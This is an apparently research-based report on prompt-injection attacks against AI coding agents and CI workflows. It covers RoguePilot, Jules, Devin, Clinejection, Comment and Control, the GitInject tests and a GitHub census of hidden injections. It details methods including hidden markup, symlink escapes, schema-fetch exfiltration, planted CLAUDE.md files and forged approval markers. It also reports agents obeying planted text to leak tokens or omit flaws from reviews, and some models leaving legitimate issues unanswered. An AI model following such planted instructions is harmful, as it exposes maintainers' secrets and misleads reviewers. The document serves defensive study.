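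Google received several reports of these problems between 21 May and 1 June 2025. On 13 June it closed the one about remote control as an issue its team was already tracking, and it did not answer questions about when a fix would come. The underlying weakness with invisible characters was older. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Google had accepted a report about it as a valid bug in February 2024. Its models were less able to read such text then, and they followed the hidden instructions more often as they improved. Jules left beta in the summer of 2025 with the weaknesses still not entirely fixed, as far as Rehberger could tell. That December, 22 months after the first report, Rehberger (2025) told an audience in *Agentic ProbLLMs* that Google had still not dealt with invisible characters in the models or their API.

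Vendors can move much faster than this. In May 2025, Rehberger told Anthropic about a way to leak data from Claude Code on a developer's own machine, and Anthropic reported a fix 11 days later. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, suggests that the difference arises because the flaws vendors left open were mostly ones they could not fix without making the product much less useful. He calls some of these systems "insecure as designed". Claude Code already asked for approval before running most commands, and the leak used a few that Anthropic had exempted by mistake, so Anthropic could fix the exemption and keep the rule. Devin had no such rule, and adding one would have interrupted customers who were paying for an agent that works without asking for approval.

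The explanation fits open internet access better than it fits invisible characters. Few people writing an issue need such characters, and ordinary software could strip most of them before the model receives the text. The Month of AI Bugs includes a post on Amp, another coding agent, whose makers had fixed the same weakness.

### RoguePilot, an attack on an interactive workspace

Rehberger attacked task agents that were working alone. In February 2026, Orca Security disclosed RoguePilot, an attack that its researcher Roi Nisimi found in GitHub Codespaces. A developer using Codespaces would probably not have noticed the attack, though having someone at the keyboard ought to help.

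A developer can open a codespace from several places on GitHub, including a repository, a pull request or an issue. When a developer opened one from an issue, Copilot immediately received the issue's description as a prompt. Orca Security first tested this with a harmless issue that requested a dark theme and ended by telling Copilot to talk like a pirate, which it did. That instruction was visible on the page, but an attacker could hide one in a comment in the issue's markup. A developer could then read the issue, see nothing wrong, and trigger the hidden instruction by opening the codespace.

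The attacker wanted the codespace's GitHub token. GitHub automatically creates a token for each codespace so that the developer can save work back to the project's repository. The token usually allows reading and writing in that repository, which is why Orca describes the outcome as a full takeover. It was stored in a file on the machine, outside the project's folder.

Copilot's file tools were supposed to stay inside that folder. The harness enforced this limit, so no wording in an issue could remove it. But the harness did not account for *symbolic links*, small files that point to other files. Orca had prepared a pull request containing a link to the file with the token. Once Copilot was led to bring that pull request into the workspace, the link was inside the permitted folder. The harness checked the link's location but not its target's, so Copilot could read the token.

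The token still had to leave the machine. Programs often keep their settings in a format called JSON, and a JSON file can include the web address of a *schema*, which describes what the file should contain. The editor in Codespaces fetched schemas automatically. If Copilot created a JSON file with the token in its schema address, the editor would request that address and send the token to the server there. Copilot didn't need its own tool for visiting websites.

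All three features made sense separately. Someone who opens a workspace from an issue almost certainly wants to work on that issue, so giving the issue to the assistant saves some typing. Programmers use symbolic links to make one file appear in two places, and some projects would break without them. Schemas let the editor point out mistakes and suggest valid settings, and fetching them was fairly safe as long as a developer had written the file or chosen to open it. That assumption no longer held once GitHub added an assistant that could write files by itself, on instructions from an issue.

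Researchers had already found this pattern in other editors. In a project covered by The Hacker News (2025), Ari Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in AI coding editors, and 24 of the flaws received CVE identifiers. The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate editor features, and every AI editor Marzouk tested was vulnerable to them. Nisimi, who had worked with Marzouk, knew of the schema problem from Cursor, whose developers had responded by turning off automatic schema fetching.

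In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a user complains that with it turned off, the editor no longer helps with even basic settings files, and that working this way is "truly horrible". A member of the Cursor team replies that the default is a deliberate security fix, but agrees that a list of trusted domains would be better. VS Code, the editor on which Cursor is based, has since added such a list, though Cursor had not yet adopted it at the time of the thread. The domains on the list would need to be chosen carefully, as the azure.com example shows.

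Orca reported RoguePilot privately and says GitHub responded promptly and worked with it on the repair. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Issues Abused in Copilot Attack Leading to Repository Takeover* credits the patch to GitHub, while The Hacker News (2026) credits it to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The flaw is closed, but none of these accounts specifies which of the three features changed. Blocking any one of them would have stopped this attack, but not necessarily a later one that used a different method to reach the token or send it out.

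Orca's advice to vendors covers the whole chain:

- treat the text of repositories, issues and pull requests as untrusted;
- do not prompt an agent automatically with such text;
- disable automatic schema fetching or restrict it heavily;
- never follow symbolic links out of the permitted workspace;
- give tokens narrow permissions and short lifetimes.

The advice on links is the easiest to apply, since software can check where a link leads before opening it, and a coding agent rarely needs to follow one outside the project. Ending automatic prompting offers limited protection, because a developer who opens the codespace and asks Copilot to fix the issue will still give it the hidden text, although they will have chosen to prompt it. Narrow tokens do not prevent theft, but they limit what an attacker can do with a stolen token. The RoguePilot token usually covered only one repository, but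 that was enough to take the repository over.

### Whose failure was it?

A coding agent can go wrong because the model follows an instruction it should have ignored, or because the harness and its settings permit an action that nobody intended. The table sorts the cases by these two causes and adds another Codex flaw that did not involve the model.

| Case | The model | The harness and its settings | Vendor's response |
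|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud, preset allowlist | Followed an issue and ran a stranger's program | Enforced the list correctly, but the list was too broad | Closed the report the same day. The domain is still listed |
| Devin | Followed issues and web pages, after refusing in one test | Open internet access, secrets within reach, no approval step | Acknowledged the report, then did not answer questions about fixes |
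| Jules, theft and remote control | Followed an issue | Tools available before approval, and approval by timeout | Closed one report as already tracked. No public date for a fix |
| Jules, invisible text | Followed characters that no person could see | Passed the characters on, then ran the resulting code | Accepted the root cause as a bug in 2024. Still open in December 2025 |
| RoguePilot | Followed text that had arrived as its prompt | Automatic prompting, unchecked links, automatic fetching | Patched |
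| Codex, branch names | Not involved | Treated part of a name as a command | Patched |

The branch-name flaw is the clearest failure of the harness alone. BeyondTrust's Phantom Labs found that a malicious branch name could let an attacker steal GitHub tokens from Codex through ordinary command injection, a close relative of SQL injection. TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'* reports that OpenAI fixed it with stronger input checks, escaping (which makes special characters count as plain text) and tighter control of tokens. The attack would have worked however obedient or sceptical the model was, and the fix didn't depend on changing the model's behaviour.

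None of these cases is a failure of the model alone, though the Jules case, which used invisible text, comes close. Jules is meant to edit and run code, so there was little reason for the harness to block either action. The harness could have removed the invisible characters, but the same request in visible text would have passed any such filter. Only the model's judgement or a person reading the plan could then have stopped it.

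In the other cases, both the model and the harness failed, though not always equally. In most of these attacks, the model came across the planted text while reading other material and had at least some chance of recognising that it didn't come from the user. The harness was most at fault in RoguePilot, where Codespaces gave Copilot the issue as its prompt, in place of the user's request. It seems a little unfair to blame the model for following it. With Devin's publishing tool, the model refused at first, but the harness had nothing to stop the attack once the model complied.

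The division matters for repairs. GitHub could make its file check follow links to their destination, and the check would then hold for every issue anyone might write, which training a model cannot assure. But a harness can only enforce limits that somebody has chosen, and the vendors of Devin and Jules had chosen very few. Moving the agent to the cloud was not enough, since every agent in these cases already ran on an isolated machine. In August 2026 Rehberger advised running unattended agents in a container or similar sandbox, and also restricting outbound access, monitoring the agent and keeping credentials out of its reach. Willison endorsed this advice.

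All of these cases are demonstrations by researchers, which show that an attack was possible against a particular product at a particular time but do not measure how often anyone comes to harm. Rehberger and Nisimi chose the targets, wrote the planted text themselves and could revise it until it worked. Rehberger mentions that Devin sometimes refused and that Gemini did not always follow invisible text, but he doesn't count the failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the posts. None of the disclosures reports a criminal using the same flaw against a real project. That is mildly reassuring, but a repository's owner might not know about an attack. In RoguePilot, the attacker would have obtained a valid token, and changes made with it could have looked like the developer's own work.

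## What changes when the agent runs automatically in a build pipeline?

A *build pipeline* is the chain of automated workflows that tests, builds and releases a project's code. A stranger can often start an agent in the pipeline by filing an issue, without waiting for a developer to open a codespace or assign a task. The agent may also work close to the credentials the project uses to publish software. An attacker who gets far enough along the chain can reach everyone who installs the next release.

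### From a stranger's issue to the agent's action

Suppose the maintainers of the calendar program add a workflow in which an agent labels each new issue. The workflow is a text file in the repository that names a *trigger*, the kind of event that starts it, such as a new issue, comment or pull request. When a stranger files an issue, GitHub finds the matching workflow and starts a *runner*, a temporary virtual machine that GitHub normally hosts.

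GitHub creates a token for the run, and the workflow file sets what the token can do, such as read the code and write to issues. The file can also pass in secrets that the owner has stored with GitHub. It usually passes in at least one, because the agent needs a key to call its model, and the owner pays for those calls.

The workflow then typically copies the repository onto the runner and assembles the prompt. Many workflow files contain a prompt template for analysing an issue, with blanks for the title and body that GitHub fills with the stranger's words. Daelman notes in *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 write-up for Aikido Security, that some workflows insert this text in a way that prevents ordinary command injection. This doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the model still reads the text. Leaving the text out of the template doesn't help either if the agent later fetches the issue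 with a tool.

The usual agent loop then starts, and the harness runs whichever tools the workflow file allows. The results go back to GitHub as labels, comments, edits or commits, and sometimes a later workflow step uses the model's answer in a command.

### The trigger and the token

Outsiders normally propose changes through a pull request from a *fork*, their own copy of the repository. GitHub's ordinary trigger for these pull requests, `pull_request`, doesn't give the run the repository's stored secrets, but the alternative, `pull_request_target`, does. An agent that reviews code needs the key to its model, so maintainers who want automatic reviews of strangers' pull requests have a reason to choose the riskier trigger.

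The vendors restrict who can start the agent. Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action are ready-made components for adding these agents to a workflow. Daelman reports that by default they run only for people with write access to the repository, though each has a setting that removes this restriction. Daelman calls Anthropic's setting "extremely dangerous" because Aikido could almost always extract a privileged token from a workflow that used it. With Codex, the owner would also have to weaken a second protection.

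A rule about who can start the agent has to hold in every mode of the product. GMO Flatt Security found that Claude Code Action checked that a human account had started the run in one mode but not in another. An attacker could use this gap to start workflows that were supposed to be closed to outsiders. GMO Flatt Security illustrated the risk with Anthropic's own issue-sorting workflow.

The trigger for a workflow sometimes stops an attack by accident. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study that ran attacks on live GitHub workflows, tested an agent that repairs failing builds. In all five runs from the repository owner's account, text planted in an error log led the agent to move a release label to unreviewed code. When the researchers tried again from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks for.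 Outsiders therefore couldn't reach the model, even though it was just as easy to fool.

The agent's token and tools determine what an attacker can do once the agent starts. The calendar project's agent, which runs whenever anyone files an issue, could be set up in two ways. In the first, it can read the code and set labels but has no command line. A stranger who fools it can get issues mislabelled, which could hide a security report but is easy to reverse. In the second, it has a command line, a token that can change the code, and the key to the project's cloud account. The same text in an issue could then let the stranger take control of the program and leave the maintainers with a large cloud bill.

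GitHub can also require a maintainer to approve each run that an outsider starts. Isbarov and colleagues point out that refusing approval stops every attack they studied, since the agent never runs. But if the maintainer approves the run, the full risk remains, because approval doesn't remove injected instructions from the text or limit what the agent can do. Requiring approval also gives up some of the automation that the maintainers wanted.

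### Secrets that leave through GitHub

A workflow in the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, used Gemini to sort issues. The agent had a Gemini key, a Google Cloud access token, and a GitHub token that could write to issues and pull requests. It was allowed to run only a few commands, including one for editing issues. Daelman found that instructions planted in an issue could make the agent write its secrets into the issue's text, where anyone could read them.

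Aikido tested this on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Daelman says at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the same weakness, but he names none of them and reports no theft from real users. Aikido sells a scanner for such problems, but it also released free detection rules.

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published a similar attack called Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University with helping. The name is a pun on "command and control", the server from which an attacker normally directs malware. This attacker needed no such server because GitHub was used both to deliver the instructions and to retrieve the secrets.

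ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a republished copy of Guan's write-up, describes three targets:

- Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review put the title of a pull request straight into its prompt. The agent then posted the repository's credentials in a comment, presented as a security finding.
- Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own key in a public issue comment.
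- GitHub's Copilot agent put credentials into a pull request after a user assigned it an issue containing hidden text.

Copilot is a task agent in this case, since a person has to assign the issue. It was also the best defended agent. GitHub had removed sensitive values from the agent's command line, scanned its commits for secrets, and restricted its network access. Each measure worked as designed, but the credentials still leaked because the first measure didn't cover other programs on the same machine, the scan recognised tokens only in their usual form, and the network filter had to allow GitHub itself.

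Anthropic rated the flaw Guan reported 9.4 out of 10 for severity, but said the action was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked one command, expanded the documentation and paid Guan $100. Guan objects that another command achieves the same result, and recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of the ones it may not. Google paid Guan $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. It reopened the case after Guan supplied evidence from Copilot's code, called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation", and paid $500.

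Kelly (2026), writing on the blog of a company that sells controls for AI agents, cites a report in The Register that none of the three vendors issued a public advisory or a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws). Guan reports no theft from real projects. The ordinary `pull_request` trigger would have protected many repositories from the attacks that came through pull requests, because it withholds stored secrets from forks.

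### Cline and the limits of a restricted token

The attack known as Clinejection ended with an unauthorised release. Cline is an open-source coding agent whose editor extension had passed five million installs. In December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Any GitHub user could start the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands in it. The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw later that month and described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). In every test on a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions planted in an issue's title.

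According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline had restricted the token so that it could read the code and write to issues but couldn't change the code. The only secret an attacker could reach directly was the key to Claude. The weakness was in the *cache*, where GitHub keeps downloaded packages so that later runs don't have to fetch them again. The issue workflow shared its cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. Someone who could run commands in the first workflow could plant altered files for the second, which held the publishing credentials. Those credentials could also publish the normal version of Cline.

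An agent with read access to the code was still dangerous because it also had a command line on a machine connected to the release process. A maintainer who checked only the token's permissions would have missed this.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email, then tried three more times to reach the company. Cline didn't act until Khan made the flaw public on 9 February, when it removed the workflow within half an hour. While replacing its credentials, it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced all its credentials.

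On 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project that users hadn't asked for. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026).

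Cline says no user data was taken and its editor extensions were unaffected. The harm was therefore small, though whoever held the token could have chosen a much more harmful program. Cline published a security advisory on the day of the altered release, which OSV lists as *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). Cline has since removed the AI workflows, stopped using the cache in workflows that publish, and switched to credentials that last for only one release.

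The attacker probably obtained the token through prompt injection. Khan saw signs of cache tampering in failed nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, and considered the issue agent the most obvious way in. Neither Khan nor Cline identifies the issue that would prove it.

### The vendors' own repositories

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on the workflows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran in their own repositories. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes a common cause: one part of the harness marked something as safe, and a later part relied on that mark while doing something more powerful.

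Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, the second and third after Anthropic had patched the one before. At first, the harness ran 23 checks on each command but treated one option as harmless text, even though the program receiving it would run it as code. Anthropic then removed the command line, but Meged could still extract secrets through reading tools that ran without approval, at one point using a public download counter to carry the data.

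Gemini CLI removed secrets from the commands it started, but those commands could still read the secrets from their parent process. OpenAI's Codex workflow ran the agent twice in the same folder, the second time with more privileges. Text planted in the first run could end up in `AGENTS.md`, which the second run loaded as trusted instructions.

Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that Google rated its flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and changed its agent's trust model for unattended runs in a way that can break existing setups. OpenAI split its workflow into separate jobs and documented `AGENTS.md` as an untrusted input. Anthropic's flaw received a CVE identifier. Neither Underhill nor Witts reports harm to real users.

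| Case | What was exposed | Reported harm to users | Fix | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPwnd | Google's keys and GitHub token | None | Google fixed its workflow in four days | Daelman mentions no advisory from Google |
| Clinejection | Cline's publishing credentials | About 4,000 downloads of an altered release | Workflow removed, credentials eventually replaced | Advisory for the altered release |
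| Comment and Control | Credentials held by three agents | None | One command blocked at Anthropic. GitHub was still exploring restrictions | None, according to Kelly |
| August 2026 study | Credentials in the Claude and Gemini workflows, and trusted instructions in the Codex one | None | All three vendors changed their products or workflows | CVE for Claude Code |

### Eleven attacks on live workflows

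These disclosures used different methods, so they can't be compared product by product. GitInject runs related tests on several products. It creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, submits the planted text and lets GitHub actually run the workflow. It then checks the outcome, such as whether a token appeared in a comment. When the attack aimed to mislead a code review, a language model judged the review and the researchers checked its verdict.

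Testing attacks in real workflows gave very different results from simulating them. Isbarov and colleagues compared 69 attack attempts with the predictions of three simulators. Fourteen of the attempts worked on GitHub. AgentDojo failed to predict ten of those, and the other two simulators failed to predict any. None of the simulators was built to reproduce a GitHub runner, where credentials may be on the disk.

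The eleven attacks steal credentials, mislead reviewers, list private repositories or run up the owner's bill. Ten worked with at least one of the models tested, which is the table's criterion for success. The exception was an attempt to steal a GitHub token through an issue.

| Agent | Successful attacks | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 of 7 | Token theft and a misled review through an instruction file, and a higher bill |
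| Codex | 5 of 5 | The same, plus token theft and a misled review through a pull request description |
| Gemini CLI | 5 of 8 | Theft of two credentials through an instruction file, misled reviews by both routes, and a higher bill |
| Cline | 2 of 3 | A list of the owner's private repositories, and a higher bill |

Codex's newest tested model, GPT-5.4, did better than the totals suggest. It resisted all four theft and review attacks, while the much older GPT-4o-mini failed against all of them. Claude Opus 4.7 also resisted the attacks through instruction files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, did not. The companies have since released newer models.

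Instruction files were the most effective way to deliver an attack. A pull request can add a file such as `CLAUDE.md`, and the workflow copies the proposed version of the repository onto the runner. The harness then loads the file as if the maintainers had written it, so the agent reviewing the pull request can receive instructions from a change that nobody has accepted. Seven of the nine models followed the injected instructions in both attacks delivered this way, while six of the nine refused every theft, review or listing attack in the text of a pull request or issue.

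In one test, Claude reviewed a pull request that contained a deliberate security flaw. It noticed the flaw when there was no planted file, but when a planted file said such code was outside the review's scope, it reported only other problems. Stealing tokens and misleading reviews through `CLAUDE.md` also worked in all five runs on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other platforms for hosting code and models.

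The results are imprecise because each attack ran five times per model, and five failures in five runs are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%. For Gemini, the researchers replaced the default trigger with `pull_request_target`. They kept the ordinary trigger for Claude and Codex, but don't explain how an outsider's pull request would get the model key that those agents need. The tests are therefore stronger evidence of what the agents do once they run than of whether any stranger could have started them.

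### What the defences cost

Isbarov and colleagues also tried defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and checked whether the agent could still complete five ordinary review tasks.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token on the runner's disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
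| Remove Markdown files, including `CLAUDE.md`, before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All three of the above | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |

The first defence is a one-line setting, `persist-credentials: false`, which had no drawbacks in these tests. Any project could use it, with or without an agent. Restricting tools stopped the thefts that needed a command line, but a misled reviewer can still do harm without one by leaving something out of its review.

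Restricting the agent to trusted authors blocked all nine attacks, but that perfect score is a little misleading because every attack came from an outsider, and the agent refuses to serve outsiders. Removing Markdown files won't work for long, because Gemini CLI can already load commands from another kind of file and a project can't easily keep up with every format that vendors add. Stopping the agent from merging code prevents one bad outcome, but the maintainer still receives the false review.

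### Who is responsible for a copied configuration?

In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub and found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Claude Code Action, 2,200 that mention Codex and 1,600 that mention Gemini. People who set up a workflow often start from a file that already works, so these counts suggest how far a mistake in a vendor's example could spread. The search didn't measure how many of the files are unsafe.

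Vendors can reasonably argue that owners share responsibility. The owner decides who can start the agent and which secrets it receives, and the vendor can't know what else is connected to the runner. Claude Code Action and Codex Action exclude people without write access by default, and Google's documentation warns about `pull_request_target`. Cline accepted the blame for its own workflow, writing that giving the agent a command line was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

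But a safe default is little help if the vendor's example turns it off. The issue-sorting example from Anthropic that Isbarov and colleagues tested allows any user to start the agent and doesn't restrict its tools. Cline's workflow used the same setting to let any user start the agent, though Cline doesn't say whether it copied the example. The attacks on Anthropic's example failed with all three Claude models in the study, but Khan's attack on Cline succeeded with another Claude model, which is a good reason not to rely on such attacks failing.

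Meged puts more of the responsibility on the vendors, saying that people who deploy an agent "inherit every assumption that the developer made" for them, and advises those people to "read the defaults, not the documentation". Witts adds that the vendors couldn't blame careless customers for failures in their own repositories. That seems right, although an outside project is exposed only if it has a similar trigger, similar permissions and something worth stealing.

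It is fair to hold owners responsible for the secrets they give an agent, but not for a check that doesn't do what its documentation promises. If the vendor fixes the check without publishing an advisory, owners may not learn that it failed. Some projects also pin their workflows to a particular version of an action, and they keep running the vulnerable version until someone tells them to change it.

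## How often is it attempted on GitHub, and do the attempts work?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, mostly on their own accounts or on copies of a project. Nakibly and Babo give a partial answer to how often other people try such attacks on real repositories. Their census, completed in November 2026, covers text on GitHub that is addressed to AI agents and hidden from people.

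### Searching for what people can't see

The census covers every public issue and pull request opened between June and September 2026, about 95 million. Nakibly and Babo added roughly 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, to include comments and extend the search back to August 2025. This brought the total to about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. They also scanned the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories, and 250,000 READMEs from brand-new repositories in case attackers preferred obscure places.

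One way to find attempts is to search for phrases typical of injections, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. Nakibly and Babo searched one month of data for 3,721 such phrases. After they excluded text by repository owners and AI review tools, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false alarms. Some were ordinary English, and others were vulnerability reports or tests of software that detects injections. Programmers often discuss prompt injection on GitHub, which leads to false alarms, and a phrase search can miss attackers who use other words or another language.

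So they searched for hidden text instead. Their detector scanned issues, pull requests and comments for invisible comments in the markup. Two language models then sorted the results, and people checked what was left.

| Step | Items remaining |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments scanned | 142.7 million |
| Contain hidden text, not counting routine markers from known bots | 4.9 million |
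| A fast model flags the text as possibly aimed at an AI agent | 34,448 |
| A stronger model, given more context, keeps it | 13,141 |
| The text does not come entirely from a template | 5,251 |
| Reviewers confirm it by hand | 2,281 |

The template step removed 60% of what the second model had kept. Many projects have a template that GitHub copies into every new issue or pull request, and the template often contains hidden guidance. Without this step, the census would have counted one sentence by a maintainer hundreds of times and attributed it to the contributors who filled in the template.

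The manual review mattered just as much. Of the 1,019 remaining items that the stronger model had labelled as attacks, reviewers confirmed only 32. They found another 11 attacks among items the model had put in a milder category. Counts of attacks that rely on a classifier alone, including those in security companies' marketing, therefore deserve suspicion.

### Four uses of hidden text

Attacks make up 43 of the 2,281 findings, or 2%. In the largest group, 1,519 findings or 67%, projects coordinate their own agents. In one project, several AI workers share a queue of issues. To take an issue, a worker posts a hidden claim on it, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the earliest claim wins. Other projects use hidden markers to route an issue to a particular agent or to record the result of a review. Nakibly and Babo counted a marker only if they had evidence that the project had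 written it and that an AI model, or the software around one, read it.

Another 374 findings (16%) steer what an agent writes. About 40% of these set the language, tone or format of reviews by a team's AI reviewer, including 43 that only request reviews in Japanese. Some are working plans that the author wanted the AI, but not human reviewers, to see. A few are advertising. One project has an instruction telling every agent to add the project's promotional header to the files the agent creates, even in other people's projects.

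The remaining 345 findings (15%) are defensive. Most of those in the four-month crawl tell agents to leave alone the part of a pull request meant for a human to fill in, such as a statement that somebody has tested the change. About a third ask the agent to identify itself. Only 4% are traps, such as a request that automated agents put robot emojis in the pull request title. Three projects account for 69% of the defensive text in the crawl, so the practice is not yet common.

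Hidden text for agents rose from 7.0 findings per million new issues and pull requests in June to 15.4 in September, mainly because hidden text for coordination between agents grew fivefold. Attacks showed no upward trend, with 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September.

The growth in coordination could still help attackers, because anyone who can comment can type a marker. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval, readiness to merge or a bypassed check. A forged marker might lead an agent to treat a change as having already passed review. They didn't examine whether the agents check who posted a marker, and they found no attack that imitated a real marker.

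### What the attackers wanted

Nineteen of the 43 attacks tried to steal secrets. In July 2026, somebody opened an issue in Google's Gemini CLI repository that looked like an ordinary bug report about keys containing special characters. It also contained hidden text, written to look like a maintenance notice, with instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate issues to copy a disguised form of the workflow's GitHub token to a place where a later step might publish it.

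In sixteen attacks, the attacker wanted the agent to do them a favour. One involved a small game bot on the chat service Discord that turns players' suggestions into GitHub issues, which the owner has a coding agent implement. A player's request for a new command included hidden instructions to make the command give that player a million points and to keep this quiet during review. The attack used no technical trick and relied on the agent treating a user's request as a specification, which is roughly what the owner had set it up to do.

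The other eight tried to forge an agent's verdict. In the repository of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a hidden note claimed that an issue had already passed review and told the sorting agent to let it through. That agent decided which issues the later automated steps could safely handle, so a false verdict would have bypassed the check.

Over half of the attacks (24) addressed a specific agent that the project ran. Seventeen of those agents sorted issues, five worked in build pipelines and two reviewed code. Nineteen attacks were in repositories owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the target agent's own tools or output fields. Those names appear only in the project's workflow files, so the attackers must have read the files first.

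The count of 43 overstates the number of separate attempts. On one day in June, a single account posted the same issue in eleven of its own repositories. The issue demanded that any agent working on it first star the account's repositories and follow the account. If those eleven count as one, there are 33 attacks, and the share aimed at stealing secrets rises from 44% to 58%.

The READMEs contained only two distinct attacks, each in a repository and in a renamed copy of it. One, added by the project's own lead developer, told visiting agents to buy a digital token. The other told coding agents to run a long download and training job without asking the user for confirmation. The 250,000 new repositories contained no attacks.

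On 10 November 2026, Nakibly and Babo checked which attacks were still online. Thirty-four of the 43 were intact, one had changed and eight had disappeared. Seven of the eight were in repositories that the account behind the June issues had deleted. Only one targeted project, Microsoft's Wassette, had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent searching old issues for duplicates can still read it. The maintainers may not have known about the attacks, because they saw only an ordinary bug report on the page.

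### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could have worked by giving all 43 to five models offline. Each model received the title and raw text of the item, along with a short description of the job the attack had targeted, such as sorting issues. It had four mock tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The researchers recorded the tool calls each model requested but did not run them. They repeated every test with the hidden text removed, and counted a response as compliance only if the model performed the injected action with the hidden text present and not without it.

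| Model | Complied | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with hidden text removed | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 16 | 4 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 22 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with eight attacks, or 19%. It followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Forgery may be easier because a sorting agent routinely applies labels, so applying the wrong one doesn't look unusual. Seven of the eight successful attacks targeted agents that sort issues. This is a problem for maintainers, who have good reason to choose a small, cheap model for an agent that runs on every new issue.

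No model complied once the hidden text was removed. This is nearly true by definition, because the injected instruction was gone, but it confirms that the hidden text caused the eight failures. Stripping hidden text from real issues would also remove the 98% of findings that aren't attacks, which makes it less clearly a good remedy.

Opus gave no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, and Sonnet gave none in 16. A blank response stops the attack but leaves the issue unsorted. Some refusals persisted after the researchers removed the hidden text, apparently because of something in the visible part. An unsorted issue matters little if the attacker wrote it. It would be more of a nuisance if a stranger could stop an agent from working on someone else's bug report by adding text to it, but the researchers didn't test this. Haiku and Sonnet often responded better, doing the legitimate task and also pointing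 out the injection.

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Each model answered only once per item, and no successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 8%. Attacks that needed several steps were scored on the first step alone. The job descriptions were generic, and a real workflow's own instructions and safeguards may be better or worse. None of the five models was a Gemini model, though four of the attacks were in the Gemini CLI repository and the best Gemini model did worse in the GitInject tests than the best Claude and OpenAI models. The replay does show that some of these attacks could work.

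### Is one in 3.3 million the real rate?

The 43 attacks are about one in every 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments. If the eleven copied issues count as one, the crawl contains 22 attacks in four months, or five to six a month across everything people opened publicly on GitHub.

The low average for GitHub is little reassurance to maintainers whose projects run agents. Most of those millions of items are in repositories with no agent to attack, and the attackers chose prominent projects that run agents in public. The Gemini CLI repository, for example, had four attacks in the data.

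The census also leaves out injections in plain view. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes how an account called hackerbot-claw targeted repositories of Datadog, a monitoring company, in February 2026. The account claimed to be an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. It filed two issues with visible text meant to manipulate the Claude-based agent that assigns new issues to teams. One contained instructions to label every open issue, and the other contained instructions to edit the file that lists who is responsible for the code. Datadog confirmed from the workflow's output that Claude identified both as attacks and ignored them. The census method would have missed both attempts, as well as the attack that Khan demonstrated against Cline's agent, because those instructions were in an issue's title.

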